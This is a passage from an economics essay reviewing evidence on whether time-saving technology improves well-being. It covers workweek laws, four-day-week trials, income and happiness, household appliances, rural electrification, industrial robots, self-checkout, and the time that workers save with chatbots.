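Women with vouchers reported a much larger drop in their unpaid work than women with cash. But among the 1,070 women who completed the study, the three groups did not differ in well-being, stress or conflict at home. Their average well-being score rose from 2.71 to 2.89, and the women who had received nothing improved about as much as the others. Taking part in the study, or some change in Kibera at the time, may have affected all three groups. If Whillans and West had looked only at the women with vouchers, they would have concluded that the vouchers improved well-being.

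The help in Kibera lasted three weeks, whereas the taps in Tangier were permanent. Three weeks may be too short to change how someone feels about her life, particularly if she knows the chores are coming back. The Kibera result shows that several free hours a week can fail to make a measurable difference, even for people who are very short of time, but it does not show that saving time is useless to poor women.

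### Can people have too much free time?

Free time might do less good once people already have plenty of it. *Having Too Little or Too Much Time* (Sharif, Mogilner and Hershfield, 2021) examined this with two large American surveys and two experiments.

In the first survey, 13,639 workers estimated that they had an average of 1.8 hours of free time on workdays. People with more free time were more satisfied with their lives, but only up to about two hours. Beyond that, satisfaction hardly changed.

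The second survey used time diaries from 21,736 people, including many without jobs. Sharif and colleagues counted an activity as free time if at least 90 percent of a separate group of people considered it discretionary, such as watching television, socializing and exercise. Respondents also rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10. Each extra hour of free time a day was associated with a rating 0.07 points higher up to about 3.4 hours, and 0.04 points lower beyond that. Ratings were highest among people with between two and five free hours.

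These differences are very small. A person with no free time would rate their life about 0.2 points lower than someone with 3.4 hours, while married people rated their lives almost 0.6 points higher than unmarried people. Free time explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in ratings. The real relationship may be stronger, because a single day's diary is an imprecise measure of someone's usual free time.

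By this measure, nearly half of the respondents had more than five hours of free time on their diary day. That probably doesn't mean half of Americans have too much, since some respondents described a Saturday, though the pattern also appeared among people who described a weekday. Depression could also leave people with fewer obligations and lower life satisfaction, and the survey had no information on mental health.

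How people used their time seemed to matter more than how much they had. Ratings fell when people spent large amounts of time alone or on activities they considered unproductive, but not when they spent it with others or on hobbies, sports and other activities that most people consider productive. Someone who saves an hour may therefore benefit more if a friend is also free.

In the first experiment, Sharif and colleagues asked 2,565 people to imagine having 15 minutes, 3.5 hours or 7 hours of free time every day for at least six months. On a scale from 1 to 7, people expected their well-being to be 5.52 with 15 minutes, 6.00 with 3.5 hours and 5.88 with 7 hours. The difference between the last two is small enough to be due to chance.

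The second experiment compared 3.5 hours with 7 hours and also told people how they would spend the time. When the time was productive, they rated their expected well-being at 6.08 with 3.5 hours and 6.20 with 7. When it was unproductive, the ratings were 5.30 and 4.90. But the instructions defined unproductive time as time that people would consider wasted, so the lower rating for 7 hours is unsurprising. Both experiments measured only what people expected to feel.

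The day reconstruction method, which the researchers in Berlin used to compare employed and unemployed people, assumes that a day gets better when someone spends more of it on pleasant activities. Henwood, Guerreiro and colleagues (2022) tested this in *The duration of daily activities* and found that people who spent longer on happier activities did not report being happier overall. Either the extra time made no difference, or people pay little attention to duration when they say how happy they are. If the second explanation is right, a technology could give someone many more pleasant hours without changing their answer to a survey.

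### Shorter hours by law

Several governments have reduced the standard workweek, so researchers can study what happens when many people gain free time at once. Japan cut its standard week from 48 hours to 40 in stages from the late 1980s. South Korea went from 44 to 40 between 2004 and 2011, starting with the largest employers. Portugal also went from 44 to 40 in the late 1990s, and France went from 39 to 35 from 2000. Employers could still ask for longer hours but usually had to pay overtime after fewer hours than before.

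Economists usually study these laws by comparing two groups of workers. Suppose life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points among workers whose hours the law reduces and by 0.1 points among similar, unaffected workers. The estimated effect is the difference, 0.2 points. This method removes the effect of anything that changed for both groups, such as an economic recovery, but the estimate will be wrong if something else changed for only one of them.

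Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee used this approach for Japan and South Korea in 2017. Life satisfaction appeared to rise more among the workers the laws were most likely to affect. They also found weak evidence that wives in South Korea became more satisfied when their husbands' hours fell. In 2019 Anthony Lepinteur found that the French and Portuguese laws made the affected workers more satisfied with both their jobs and their leisure.

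Robert Rudolf's 2014 study of South Korea was less encouraging. After the law shortened the work week, workers became more satisfied with their hours, but he found no significant effect on their job or life satisfaction. He suggested that employers may have expected them to do the same work in less time, which would have made each hour harder.

Laws have an advantage over voluntary trials because workers and companies do not decide whether to take part. But the results may not carry over to most labor-saving tools. The laws give friends and relatives time off together, which a faster washing machine does not, and having Saturdays off is different from saving ten minutes several times a day.

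### The four-day week

In a four-day week trial, employees work fewer hours for the same pay. *Assessing health, wellbeing, and working life impacts of a 4-day week* distinguishes this from part-time work, in which pay falls too, and from squeezing the same hours into fewer days. Advocates describe the goal as "100–80–100", meaning that employees produce all of their previous output in 80 percent of the time for full pay. A company that achieves this has become more efficient and has given its employees the benefit as free time.

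The largest study, *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being* (Fan, Schor and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), followed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six countries. The companies first had about eight weeks to reorganize their work, according to Scientific American's *The Biggest Trial Yet Confirms Four-Day Workweek Makes Employees Happier*. Fan and colleagues then compared employees' answers from before and after the six-month trial.

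Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. The improvements were largest for burnout and job satisfaction and smallest for physical health, according to HealthDay. Hours fell by an average of about five a week, less than a full eight-hour day. Employees whose hours fell by eight or more improved the most.

For comparison, the study also included about 290 employees at 12 companies that kept their normal week, and they did not show similar gains. Fan told Gizmodo that these companies had been interested in the trial but decided against it for various reasons. This makes them a better comparison than companies that had never considered a four-day week. But a company might have opted out because business was bad or its managers could not agree, and either could also affect how its employees felt.

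An earlier version of the study covered 2,134 employees at 123 organizations and had no comparison companies. The journal rejected it in March 2024, then reconsidered after the researchers appealed. The reviewers' objections are in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review File* (2025), and the comparison companies answer only some of them:

- Companies volunteered. Those with plenty of money, or with managers who already cared about their employees' well-being, may have been more likely to join.
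- Employees knew about the trial and may have wanted to keep the shorter week, which gave them a reason to report good results.
- The first and last surveys took place in different seasons, and six months may be too short to see whether the benefits fade.
- All the companies were supposed to cut hours, yet some employees worked as long as before or longer. They may have been unusually busy or disappointed, which would make the employees whose hours fell look better by comparison.

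One reviewer also pointed out that companies may have saved time by dropping dull meetings and busywork, which might have made employees happier even without the extra free time. Similarly, a labor-saving tool that removes the worst part of a job could help people even if they work as long as before.

Earlier trials found similar improvements but had weaker designs. *Exploring the health and well-being benefits of reduced working hours*, a 2026 review, describes Icelandic trials in which about 2,500 workers in offices, schools, hospitals and other workplaces went from 40 hours a week to 35 or 36. They reported less stress and more time with their families. They also used some of the extra time to take on more of the household chores. In a British trial with 61 companies and about 2,900 employees, 1,967 people answered the first survey and 1,682 the last. If the people who stopped answering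 were less happy with the trial, the average would overstate the benefits.

The evidence that shorter hours at full pay reduce burnout is fairly good, because many workplaces and countries have had similar results. The size of the effect and whether it lasts are less certain. The 2025 study also covered only companies that expected to manage with fewer hours. One reviewer doubted that hospitals could do the same without hiring more staff, since "working smarter" saves little time when the job is looking after patients.

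### Do people get happier as countries get richer?

Labor-saving technology also makes whole societies richer, because people can produce more in an hour. In 1974 the economist Richard Easterlin argued that the added wealth had not made people happier. At any given time, rich Americans were happier than poor Americans. Yet average happiness in the United States showed no clear upward trend between 1946 and 1970, even though incomes grew a great deal. He later pointed to Japan, where income per person grew about fivefold between 1958 and 1987 with no apparent rise in life satisfaction.

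Easterlin's explanation was that people judge their income by comparing it with other people's and with what they are used to. As in positional competition, nobody moves up in rank when everyone's income doubles.

Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disputed his evidence in 2008, using surveys from many more countries. They found that people in richer countries are clearly more satisfied with their lives, with no income above which the relationship stops. Average satisfaction roughly follows the equation

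S = a + b × ln(Y)

Here Y is income per person, ln is the natural logarithm, and a and b are constants. Because of the logarithm, doubling income always adds the same amount to satisfaction, 0.69 × b. Going from $2,000 a year to $4,000 has the same effect as going from $40,000 to $80,000, so an extra $1,000 raises a poor person's satisfaction far more than a rich person's.

Stevenson and Wolfers found that a given percentage difference in income went with about the same difference in satisfaction between countries as between people within a country. If only people's income rank within their own country mattered, the difference between countries should have been much smaller. They also showed that the Japanese satisfaction survey had changed its questions several times, and that satisfaction tended to rise as the economy grew while the questions stayed the same.

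Their estimates of b are roughly a third of a standard deviation, so doubling income would raise satisfaction by about 0.23 standard deviations, or nearly half a point on a ladder from 0 to 10. At 2 percent growth a year, income takes 35 years to double. A gain of that size is valuable, but over 35 years a change in the survey, rising inequality or weaker social ties could easily hide it. This is one reason economists have found the question so hard to settle.

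Easterlin and colleagues replied in 2010 that happiness rises in economic booms and falls in recessions, which can make growth look beneficial over a few years. Over periods of ten years or more, they found no relationship between how fast a country grew and how much happier its people became. Stevenson and Wolfers acknowledge that the United States still fits Easterlin's argument. Americans have become much richer since the early 1970s, but not happier. This may be partly because much of the income growth went to people who were already rich.

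Researchers also disagreed about how income affects day-to-day feelings. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' emotional well-being stopped improving at household incomes of about $75,000 a year. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth used a phone app to ask employed Americans at random moments how they felt, and found that happiness kept rising with income well above that level.

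Killingsworth and Kahneman reanalyzed the data together in 2023, with Barbara Mellers as mediator. They concluded that the older survey could distinguish degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness, because most people gave the highest possible answers. In Killingsworth's data, happiness leveled off only among the least happy fifth, at an income of about $100,000. Among the rest it kept rising with income, and among the happiest it rose faster at high incomes. Overall, though, typical happiness was only about five points higher on a 100-point scale at an income of $250,000 than at $15,000.

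This settles much of the disagreement about whether rich Americans feel better than other Americans. It does not show that money caused the difference, since cheerful people may earn more. It also does not answer Easterlin's question about what happens to happiness when everyone gets richer at once.

### Why national trends say little about labor-saving technology

Stevenson and Wolfers also reported in 2009 that American women's happiness had declined since the early 1970s, both in absolute terms and compared with men's. Women were happier than men when the surveys began, but no longer were by the mid-2000s. In Europe, women's life satisfaction had also fallen relative to men's.

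The decline coincided with the large drop in American women's housework after 1965, but that doesn't show that less housework made women unhappy. More women took jobs in the same period, divorce became more common, and women may have begun to compare their lives with men's instead of with other women's. They may also have felt freer to admit dissatisfaction. Without these changes, women's happiness might have risen.

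National income is just as hard to interpret. Growth brings better medicine, larger homes and more schooling, along with commuting and pollution. National income also leaves out unpaid housework. If a washing machine saves a woman five hours of washing a week and she spends them resting, national income does not change, apart from the sale of the machine. If the machine replaces a laundress she used to pay, national income may even fall.

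Most American happiness surveys also started too late to show the effect of the first appliances. There is no representative survey of women's life satisfaction from 1910, and the survey Stevenson and Wolfers used for American women began in 1972, decades after washing machines had become common.

### Getting used to a better life

Even good surveys taken at the right time would be hard to interpret, because people adapt to many changes. An improvement pleases them at first and then becomes ordinary. Andrew Clark and colleagues followed Germans through twenty years of surveys and reported in 2008 that life satisfaction tended to return to its earlier level after events such as marriage and the death of a spouse. But men who lost their jobs and stayed unemployed showed little sign of adapting.

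People can adapt quickly even to gaining something they badly need. In 2018 Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga published an experiment in which a charity gave simple new houses to very poor families in Latin America. The families became much more satisfied, but about 60 percent of the gain disappeared after another eight months on average. The Tangier interviews took place about five months after the taps arrived, so some of the improvement may have faded later.

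People may rate their lives lower without feeling worse, because they have changed how they use the scale. Suppose a woman who carries water every day rates her life at 6 out of 10. She gets a tap and rates it at 8, and two years later she rates it at 6 again. She may have stopped noticing the tap and feel as she did before she got it. Or she may still feel better than she did then, but have a higher idea of what a 10 would be, perhaps because her neighbors have bought refrigerators. We can't tell which from her ratings alone.

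The same problem affects comparisons over a century. If people in 1930 and people today both rate their lives at 7, their lives may be equally satisfying, or people today may expect more of a life before they rate it a 7. Economists who find no increase in happiness cannot tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

One way around the problem is to ask people to compare their lives now with their lives before, so that they judge both by the same standard. In Tangier, answers to this question showed by far the largest improvement in well-being. But these answers may be biased, because someone who has just paid for a tap may assume that life must have improved.

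The households' later behavior suggests that they did not want to carry water again. Two years after the loans began, Devoto and colleagues checked the water company's records and found that only 5 percent of the households they had helped were behind on more than half of what they owed. The company had not disconnected any of them, and their water use had not fallen, though they could have gone back to the free public taps at any time. This doesn't prove that they still felt happier, since people also pay to keep things they have stopped enjoying.

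## Who gets the benefit when a machine takes over work?

The families in Tangier who paid for a tap had been carrying the water themselves, so the time saved was theirs. Often, though, the benefit of a machine goes to someone other than the person whose work it replaces. When a family replaced its laundress with an electric washer, it saved her wages and she lost her income.

### Did appliances let women take paid jobs?

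In *Engines of Liberation* (2005), the economists Jeremy Greenwood, Ananth Seshadri and Mehmet Yorukoglu argued that appliances brought many married American women into paid work. In their model, each household decides whether to buy modern equipment, which does the same housework with less labor, and whether the wife should take a job. As the equipment gets cheaper, more households buy it and more wives take jobs. They concluded that appliances could account for more than half of the rise in married women's employment during the 20th century.

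By the 1960s, women with jobs did less than half as much housework as other women. Appliances may have made it possible to run a home in fewer hours. Housewives' hours barely fell before 1965, but that figure leaves out the women who took jobs, and housewives may have used the same machines to do more.

The model shows that appliances could have had a large effect, but the size depends on its assumptions. Coen-Pirani, León and Lugauer (2010), in *The effect of household appliances on female labor force participation*, looked for direct evidence in the 1960 and 1970 censuses. They used single women's ownership of appliances to predict that of married women in the same state. Single women's employment did not rise in the 1960s, so a rise in their ownership probably had other causes, such as lower prices. They concluded that appliances did help bring married women into work. But the same method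 later gave much the same result for televisions in Brazil, which don't save housework, so their estimate may include the effects of other differences between states.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. *Assessing the Engines of Liberation* (Cavalcanti and Tavares, 2008) estimates that cheaper appliances explain about 10 to 15 percent of the rise in British women's employment between 1975 and 1999. The economist Emanuela Cardia studied American counties in 1940 and 1950 and found that modern stoves and refrigerators had no clear effect on how many women worked, though they helped more women enter professional occupations (described in Buttet and Dolar, 2015). These studies cover different machines and decades, so they do not refute the claim that appliances explain more than half of the rise in women's employment, but they give it little support.

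### Electricity in rural South Africa

After apartheid ended, South Africa's electricity company, Eskom, connected about 2 million households to the grid by 2001. In *The Effects of Rural Electrification on Employment*, Dinkelman (2010) studied rural communities in KwaZulu-Natal, where almost 80 percent of households cooked with wood. Women's employment grew no faster in communities that got electricity between 1996 and 2001 than in those that did not. But politics and poverty had influenced which places Eskom chose, so this comparison could be misleading.

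Dinkelman therefore used the slope of the land. Power lines are cheaper to build on flat ground, so Eskom tended to connect flatter communities first. She argued that slope had no other effect on jobs in this area, where farming was poor everywhere. She estimated that electricity raised women's employment by 9 to 9.5 percentage points, from about 7 percent. In a typical community with 264 women, the number with work would rise from 18 to 41.

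She also examined pay, using surveys of larger districts. With an average increase in electrification, women's wages fell by about 20 percent, although this estimate is imprecise. They may have fallen because more women were competing for the same few jobs. Women worked longer, but their earnings did not clearly change, while men's earnings rose by about 16 percent. If these estimates are right, electricity got women into paid work, but men received more of the extra money.

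*Rural electrification, gender and the labor market* (2018) reports a better result for women. It found that electricity raised the yearly incomes of men and women in paid work in both India and South Africa.

The new jobs may not come from time saved on housework. Electricity also lets people earn money at home, for example by charging phones or cutting hair, and Dinkelman had no data on how people spent their time. The slope method has a more serious problem. Bensch, Gotz and Peters (2020) repeated the analysis in *Effects of rural electrification on employment* and found that slope was related to women's employment even in places without electricity. Slope also affected roads, which can bring jobs too, and it only weakly predicted who got electricity, which makes the estimated size of the effect unreliable. In a randomized trial in rural Kenya, Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine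 Wolfram found that connecting homes to the grid made no clear economic difference in the short run. The South African study is therefore weak evidence that saving time on chores leads women to take jobs.

### Is a paid job a gain if leisure stays the same?

Over the 20th century, American women aged 25 to 54 replaced about 18 hours of housework a week with paid work. Their leisure hardly changed, but they now earned money for much of their work. At $20 an hour, 18 hours of work brings in $360 a week before taxes. If machines keep the home as clean and the meals as good as before, the family gains most of this money after paying for the machines, the commute and any child care. The gain is smaller if the family gives up home-cooked meals it liked.

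Earning her own money can also make a woman more independent, even if her household becomes no richer. She may have more say in how the household spends its income, and she can more easily leave a bad marriage.

But a woman who takes a paid job may end up with a double burden. In the 1960s, a woman with a 40-hour job typically worked about 66 hours a week including housework, 11 more than a woman without a job. The sociologist Arlie Hochschild later called the unpaid part "the second shift." Men still did little housework, so a husband could share his wife's wages without doing much more at home.

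Many women preferred the job anyway, and their choice is some evidence that they gained. That evidence is weaker when their families could not pay the rent without their wages. The working mothers in Kibera may have had little choice about either their jobs or their chores.

### Industrial robots, jobs and wages

A factory owner decides whether to buy a robot and receives the savings first. Workers may benefit if the company expands or raises pay, and customers if it lowers prices.

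In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied how robots affected American local labor markets between 1990 and 2007. Nobody had counted the robots in each area, so they estimated its exposure from the industries there:

exposure = s₁R₁ + s₂R₂ + s₃R₃ + …

Here s is an industry's share of local jobs, and R is the number of robots the industry added nationally per thousand workers. If a fifth of a town's workers make cars, car makers add 30 robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, the town's exposure is 6. An American industry might buy robots because of something that also affects its workers, such as a slump in sales. To reduce this problem, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American adoption from the robots that the same industries had adopted in Europe.

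By one estimate, one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people with jobs by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 percent. Brookings' *Robots make your work less meaningful* cites estimates that a robot displaces 6.2 workers in the United States and 3.4 in six European countries.

Other countries have had different results. *Robots, Meaning, and Self-Determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2023) reports in its review of the evidence that German factories lost jobs to robots, but service industries added enough jobs to offset the loss. In Japan, robots increased employment. In the Netherlands, they raised average hourly wages, but wages tended to fall for blue-collar workers and people doing routine tasks. Companies that install robots often hire more people, while competitors without robots cut jobs. A study of only the companies that buy robots can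 therefore find job growth even when total employment falls.

### Fewer injuries, more distress

*Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) used the same measure of exposure to study American workers' health from 2005 to 2011. The table shows the estimated effect of 1.34 more robots per thousand workers.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Workplace injuries per 100 full-time workers | Down 1.2 (16%) |
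| Deaths related to drugs or alcohol | Up 10.5% |
| Days of poor mental health in the past month | Up 0.56 (15%) |
| Suicides | No clear change |

Exposure rose by only 0.37 robots per thousand workers in those years. That would mean about 0.33 fewer injuries per 100 workers, 3 percent more drug and alcohol deaths and 4 percent more days of poor mental health. The most serious injuries, those that kept people away from work, did not clearly decline. The paper's average rate of drug and alcohol deaths, 391 per 100,000 people, is many times higher than usual figures for overdoses, so its definition of these deaths may be unusually broad.

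Injuries can fall while distress rises because the figures cover different people. The injury rate covers people still working at the plants, where robots have taken over some of the lifting and welding. The figures for deaths and mental health cover everyone in the area, including laid-off factory workers and their families. Some of the drop in injuries may even have come from dangerous jobs disappearing, which leaves those workers safer but unemployed. Both effects can also reach the same person, since a welder who no longer burns his hands may worry about how long he will keep his job.

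Gihleb and colleagues also followed individual German workers and found that those more exposed to robots were less likely to have a disability or a physically demanding job. They found no clear effect on mental health or life satisfaction, which they think is because robots caused few layoffs in Germany, where many factory workers retrained and the decline in manufacturing mostly affected young people choosing their first jobs. If so, losing work or fearing job loss probably harmed Americans' mental health more than the robots themselves did. But Abeliansky and Beulmann used the same German survey with a different method and found that mental health did get worse.

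Robots can also change the jobs that remain. Nikolova and colleagues combined surveys of workers in 20 European countries with data on robots in 14 industries. They estimate that doubling the number of robots per worker makes people rate their work 0.9 percent less meaningful and their freedom to decide how to work 1 percent lower. These effects are small, but some industries have added many robots. If food manufacturers used as many as car makers, the estimated declines would be 6.8 and 7.5 percent.

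The loss of autonomy fell mainly on workers with repetitive tasks. A robot can set the pace and order of the work, so the person beside it mainly has to keep up. People who worked with computers lost no autonomy, perhaps because they controlled the machine. Work became less meaningful for most kinds of workers, not only those with repetitive tasks.

### When the customer does the work

A company can also save labor by handing a task to its customers. *Pseudo-Automation* (2024), a study based on interviews with cashiers, calls machines such as self-checkouts "pseudo-automation" because a person still does the work but the store no longer pays for it.

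Gas stations provide the best measurements. The share of American stations with self-service pumps rose from 8 percent in 1972 to 80 percent by 1997. Basker, Foster and Klimek (2017), in *Customer-Employee Substitution*, used census records from 1977 to 1992 and found that self-service stations employed about a quarter fewer attendants per pump. They estimate that customers supplied about a quarter of the labor.

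Suppose four attendants sell 4,000 gallons a day, or 1,000 each. If customers take over a quarter of the work, three attendants can sell the same amount, or 1,333 each. Official statistics would show productivity rising by a third, although total work had not changed. In practice, some of the improvement was probably real, because attendants had often stood idle between cars. Drivers may also have lost little time, since they already had to wait while an attendant filled the tank.

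Statistics can miss productivity growth when a whole service moves into the home. Coyle (2019), in *Do‐it‐yourself Digital*, uses an example from Becker. Safety razors and electric razors let men shave at home instead of walking to the barber and waiting. A shave took much less time, but barbers' recorded productivity did not rise, and national income does not count shaving yourself. At gas stations, by contrast, the statistics can exaggerate productivity growth because they still count the gasoline.

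Coyle thinks online banking and travel booking have had a similar effect. In Britain, the number of bank branches fell by 34 percent after 2003, and the share of adults banking online rose from 30 percent in 2007 to 63 percent in 2017. Statistics do not show how long people spend on these tasks, but Coyle is almost certain it is less than they used to spend going to the bank and queueing. She also cites an estimate by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist at the time, that online search saves Americans time worth about $65 billion a year. Google had an obvious interest in a high figure, but few people would go back to looking everything up in a library.

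Whether supermarket self-checkout saves a customer time depends on the line for the cashier. Suppose a cashier scans a basket in two minutes and a customer takes four. Self-checkout saves the customer three minutes if the line is five minutes long, but takes her two minutes longer if there is no line. The store saves two minutes of wages either way. It may then employ fewer cashiers, which makes the line longer and leads more people to choose self-checkout, including some who could previously have paid a cashier without waiting.

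*Please Wait, Help is on the Way* also lists machine errors among shoppers' common complaints. In an article from Toronto Metropolitan University (2026), the researcher Lajante warns that calling shoppers' work "consumer empowerment" hides who profits from it. Competition may force stores to pass on their savings as lower prices, but a store with few competitors can keep the savings.

### Should technology make workers' skills more valuable?

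Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) that companies and governments should favor technology that makes human skills and expertise more valuable. Expertise earns a high wage only if people need it and few have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but controllers earn about $145,000 a year and crossing guards about $40,000, mainly because training a controller takes years. The table shows how the three economists classify new technologies.

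| Type of technology | Example | Value of workers' expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Makes workers faster at their present tasks | Electric cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Improves an existing machine | Faster cable stripper | May rise or fall |
| Takes over a task | Cable-installing robot | Falls |
| Lets less expert workers do experts' tasks | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for experts |
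| Creates new tasks | Fiber-optic networks | Rises |

A faster tool can raise or lower a worker's hourly earnings because it can also lower the price of the work. Suppose a better cable stripper lets an electrician install 50 percent more cable in an hour. If the price per meter falls by 20 percent, an hour's work brings in 20 percent more (1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2). If the price falls by 40 percent, it brings in 10 percent less. The price is less likely to fall that far if customers order much more cable as it gets cheaper to install.

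A tool's designers partly determine which type it is. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for aircraft maintenance. The first gives such detailed instructions that an untrained person can do the job, so airlines no longer have to pay mechanics' wages. The second suggests tests and repairs to trained mechanics and helps them with difficult faults. The third teaches them to maintain spacecraft, which few people can do yet. Similarly, Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors, which saved them time, but went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, which could replace their skill at telling stories.

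Acemoglu and colleagues consider only the last type in the table to be clearly good for workers. They cite an estimate that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 worked in specialties that did not exist in 1940. But new jobs are not always well paid. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery, where many people can do the work and wages are low.

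They expect companies to invest too little in technology that helps workers, because replacing expertise is often more profitable. They also point out that American tax law favors spending on machines over spending on workers. Their proposals include changing that law, giving workers more say, and protecting workers from companies that would train AI on their expertise without paying them.

In *Labor-Displacing Technology Is Good for Labor*, the think tank ITIF replies that living standards rise largely because people produce the same things with less labor. Displaced workers can produce something else, and customers can spend what they save. If driverless taxis lower fares, for example, passengers have more money for other things, and companies need people to build and maintain the cars. ITIF adds that many jobs are exhausting or dull, and surveys find low job satisfaction among cashiers,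 laborers and hand packers. It thinks technology should do more of this work instead of assisting the people who do it.

ITIF also cites government figures on workers displaced from jobs they had held for at least three years. About 66 percent had found new jobs, as had 74.5 percent of those aged 25 to 54. Most of those who had found full-time work earned at least as much as before. Losing a job is therefore usually not the end of a career. But about a third of the workers, some of whom may have retired, had not found new jobs, and the earnings comparison excludes them and people who could find only part-time work. The figures also cover workers displaced for any reason, and people may find it harder to replace their income when a machine has made their skills obsolete than when their employer has moved away.

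Acemoglu and colleagues write that automation is not immoral and often lowers prices, so ITIF exaggerates when it suggests that its opponents want nobody to lose a job. The economist Joshua Gans says in *WTF is pro worker AI* that he wants technology to raise welfare and reduce inequality, but he cannot tell from their paper what counts as pro-worker AI. The category is hard to apply partly because workers are also customers and compete with one another. A tool that helps new aircraft mechanics learn faster may lower the pay of experienced ones and also make flights cheaper for both.

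Suppose a cable-installing robot costs one electrician $10,000 a year in lost pay and saves each of 1,000 households $20 a year. The total gain is twice the loss, but the electrician gets back only $20, and only if his own home needs cable. The households could pay him $10,000 a year and still be better off, but the market doesn't require them to. ITIF would help him through retraining, while Acemoglu and colleagues would also try to change which machines companies build. Germany has more robots per worker than the United States but seems to have had fewer disruptive job losses, which gives some support to retraining. Retraining helps less when the new job pays much less than the old one, or when the worker is close to retirement.

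## What has generative AI done to people's time so far?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, can write text, answer questions and draft code. In surveys from 2024 and 2025, people who used them at work reported saving a few percent of their working hours. Researchers disagree about what happened to that time. Danish workers say they mostly used it for other work, while Korean workers seem to have used some of it for breaks. One American study finds longer workdays, and another finds more leisure at home.

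### How much time chatbots save at work

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2023 and about as many a year later. The workers came from 11 occupations in which chatbots looked useful, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. In the second survey, users said they saved an average of 25 minutes on days when they used a chatbot. But the typical user used one only every third or fourth day, so the average saving was 2.8 percent of working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. The average ranged from 6.8 percent for marketing staff whose employers encouraged chatbots to 0.6 percent for teachers whose schools did not.

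Experiments have found much larger effects. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang reported that ChatGPT cut the time people needed for professional writing tasks by 37 percent. The two results are compatible, because most jobs consist of many tasks:

share of the week saved = share of the week spent on the task × share of the task's time saved

Someone who spends a tenth of her week on such writing would save 3.7 percent of the week. The Danish users spent only 5 to 6 percent of their hours with a chatbot even on days when they used one. Experimenters have also tended to pick the jobs that suit chatbots best.

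Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, found a similar average in South Korea. They surveyed 5,512 workers in all kinds of jobs in May and June 2025. Those who had used generative AI for work in the previous week said it had cut their working time by 3.8 percent. Across all workers, including non-users, the saving was 1.4 percent. About half of the users saved almost no time, while a few saved more than 20 percent. Data analysis and problem-solving took 11.8 percent less time, but a few tasks, such as handling customer complaints, took longer. Less experienced workers saved more time.

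These figures are workers' own estimates, which depend on memory and on imagining how long a task would have taken without AI. Humlum and Vestergaard cite a study of Microsoft's assistant Copilot that suggests people overstate their gains.

### What employees do with the time

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), a later version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard report that 85 percent of the Danish users spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. About 30 percent spent more time on the same task, which is a form of rebound, and fewer than 10 percent took more breaks or leisure. (Respondents could give more than one answer.)

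Some of the other tasks exist only because of AI. About 17 percent of chatbot users had taken on entirely new tasks where employers promoted chatbots, compared with 8 percent where employers did not. About a third of the new AI-related work was checking AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance. Even among teachers who had not used a chatbot, 10 percent reported new work, mostly monitoring and responding to their students' use of AI.

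To see whether users worked fewer hours, Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official monthly records of hours and pay. They compared the change in users' hours after November 2022 with the change among similar workers who did not use chatbots. They found no difference as of December 2024, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2 percent. Even people who used chatbots every day showed no clear effect.

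If users had taken the whole 2.8 percent as shorter paid hours, the drop would probably have appeared in the records, but smaller or informal changes could easily go unrecorded. An employee who leaves early on Fridays or answers messages at night may have the same recorded hours as before.

Pay did not change measurably either. In the 2025 version of the paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that workers received 3 to 7 percent of their productivity gains as higher earnings. Employers and customers may have received most of the rest, unless the new tasks used it up.

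The Korean survey suggests that workers kept more of the gain. Suh and Oh asked users to rate their current output, counting their output before AI as 100. Users who saved more time did not tend to produce more (the correlation between time saved and the change in output was 0.008). The share of users' work time that went to breaks and idling also rose by 1.3 percentage points. Suh and Oh conclude that workers took the gain mainly as leisure on the job, perhaps because many of them have a fixed amount of work to do.

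The correlation only weakly supports this conclusion. It would also have been zero if every user had produced 10 percent more, regardless of how much time each had saved. And 36 percent of users said their output had fallen, which some of them attributed to being new to the tools.

The rise in leisure also looks too small to account for the time saved. Suppose someone is at work for 40 hours a week and actively works for 35 of them. A 3.8 percent cut in active work frees about 80 minutes, but a rise in leisure of 1.3 percent of 40 hours is about 30 minutes. The rest may have gone to shorter hours or other work, or people may have overestimated the time they saved.

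The two countries' results may differ partly because people were asked different questions. The Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may not have wanted to admit to longer breaks. Suh and Oh calculated leisure from separate questions about total and active hours. This avoids that embarrassment but depends on people estimating both correctly.

### Better work, or only less of it?

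An employee can also benefit if AI takes over the dullest part of the job. Suh and Oh asked workers which of their tasks gave them a sense of achievement. In their model, fulfillment from work is

M = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

h is the time spent on a task and w is how meaningful the worker finds it. Suppose a teacher likes planning lessons and dislikes filling in forms. A tool that fills in the forms leaves her more time for planning, so M rises. A tool that plans the lessons lowers M if she spends the saved time on more forms, even though it saves just as many minutes.

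The share of time that users spent on fulfilling tasks seems to have risen in some occupations and fallen in others. The effect on each person depends heavily on one task, because the task that AI sped up most accounted for about 70 percent of a user's total time saved.

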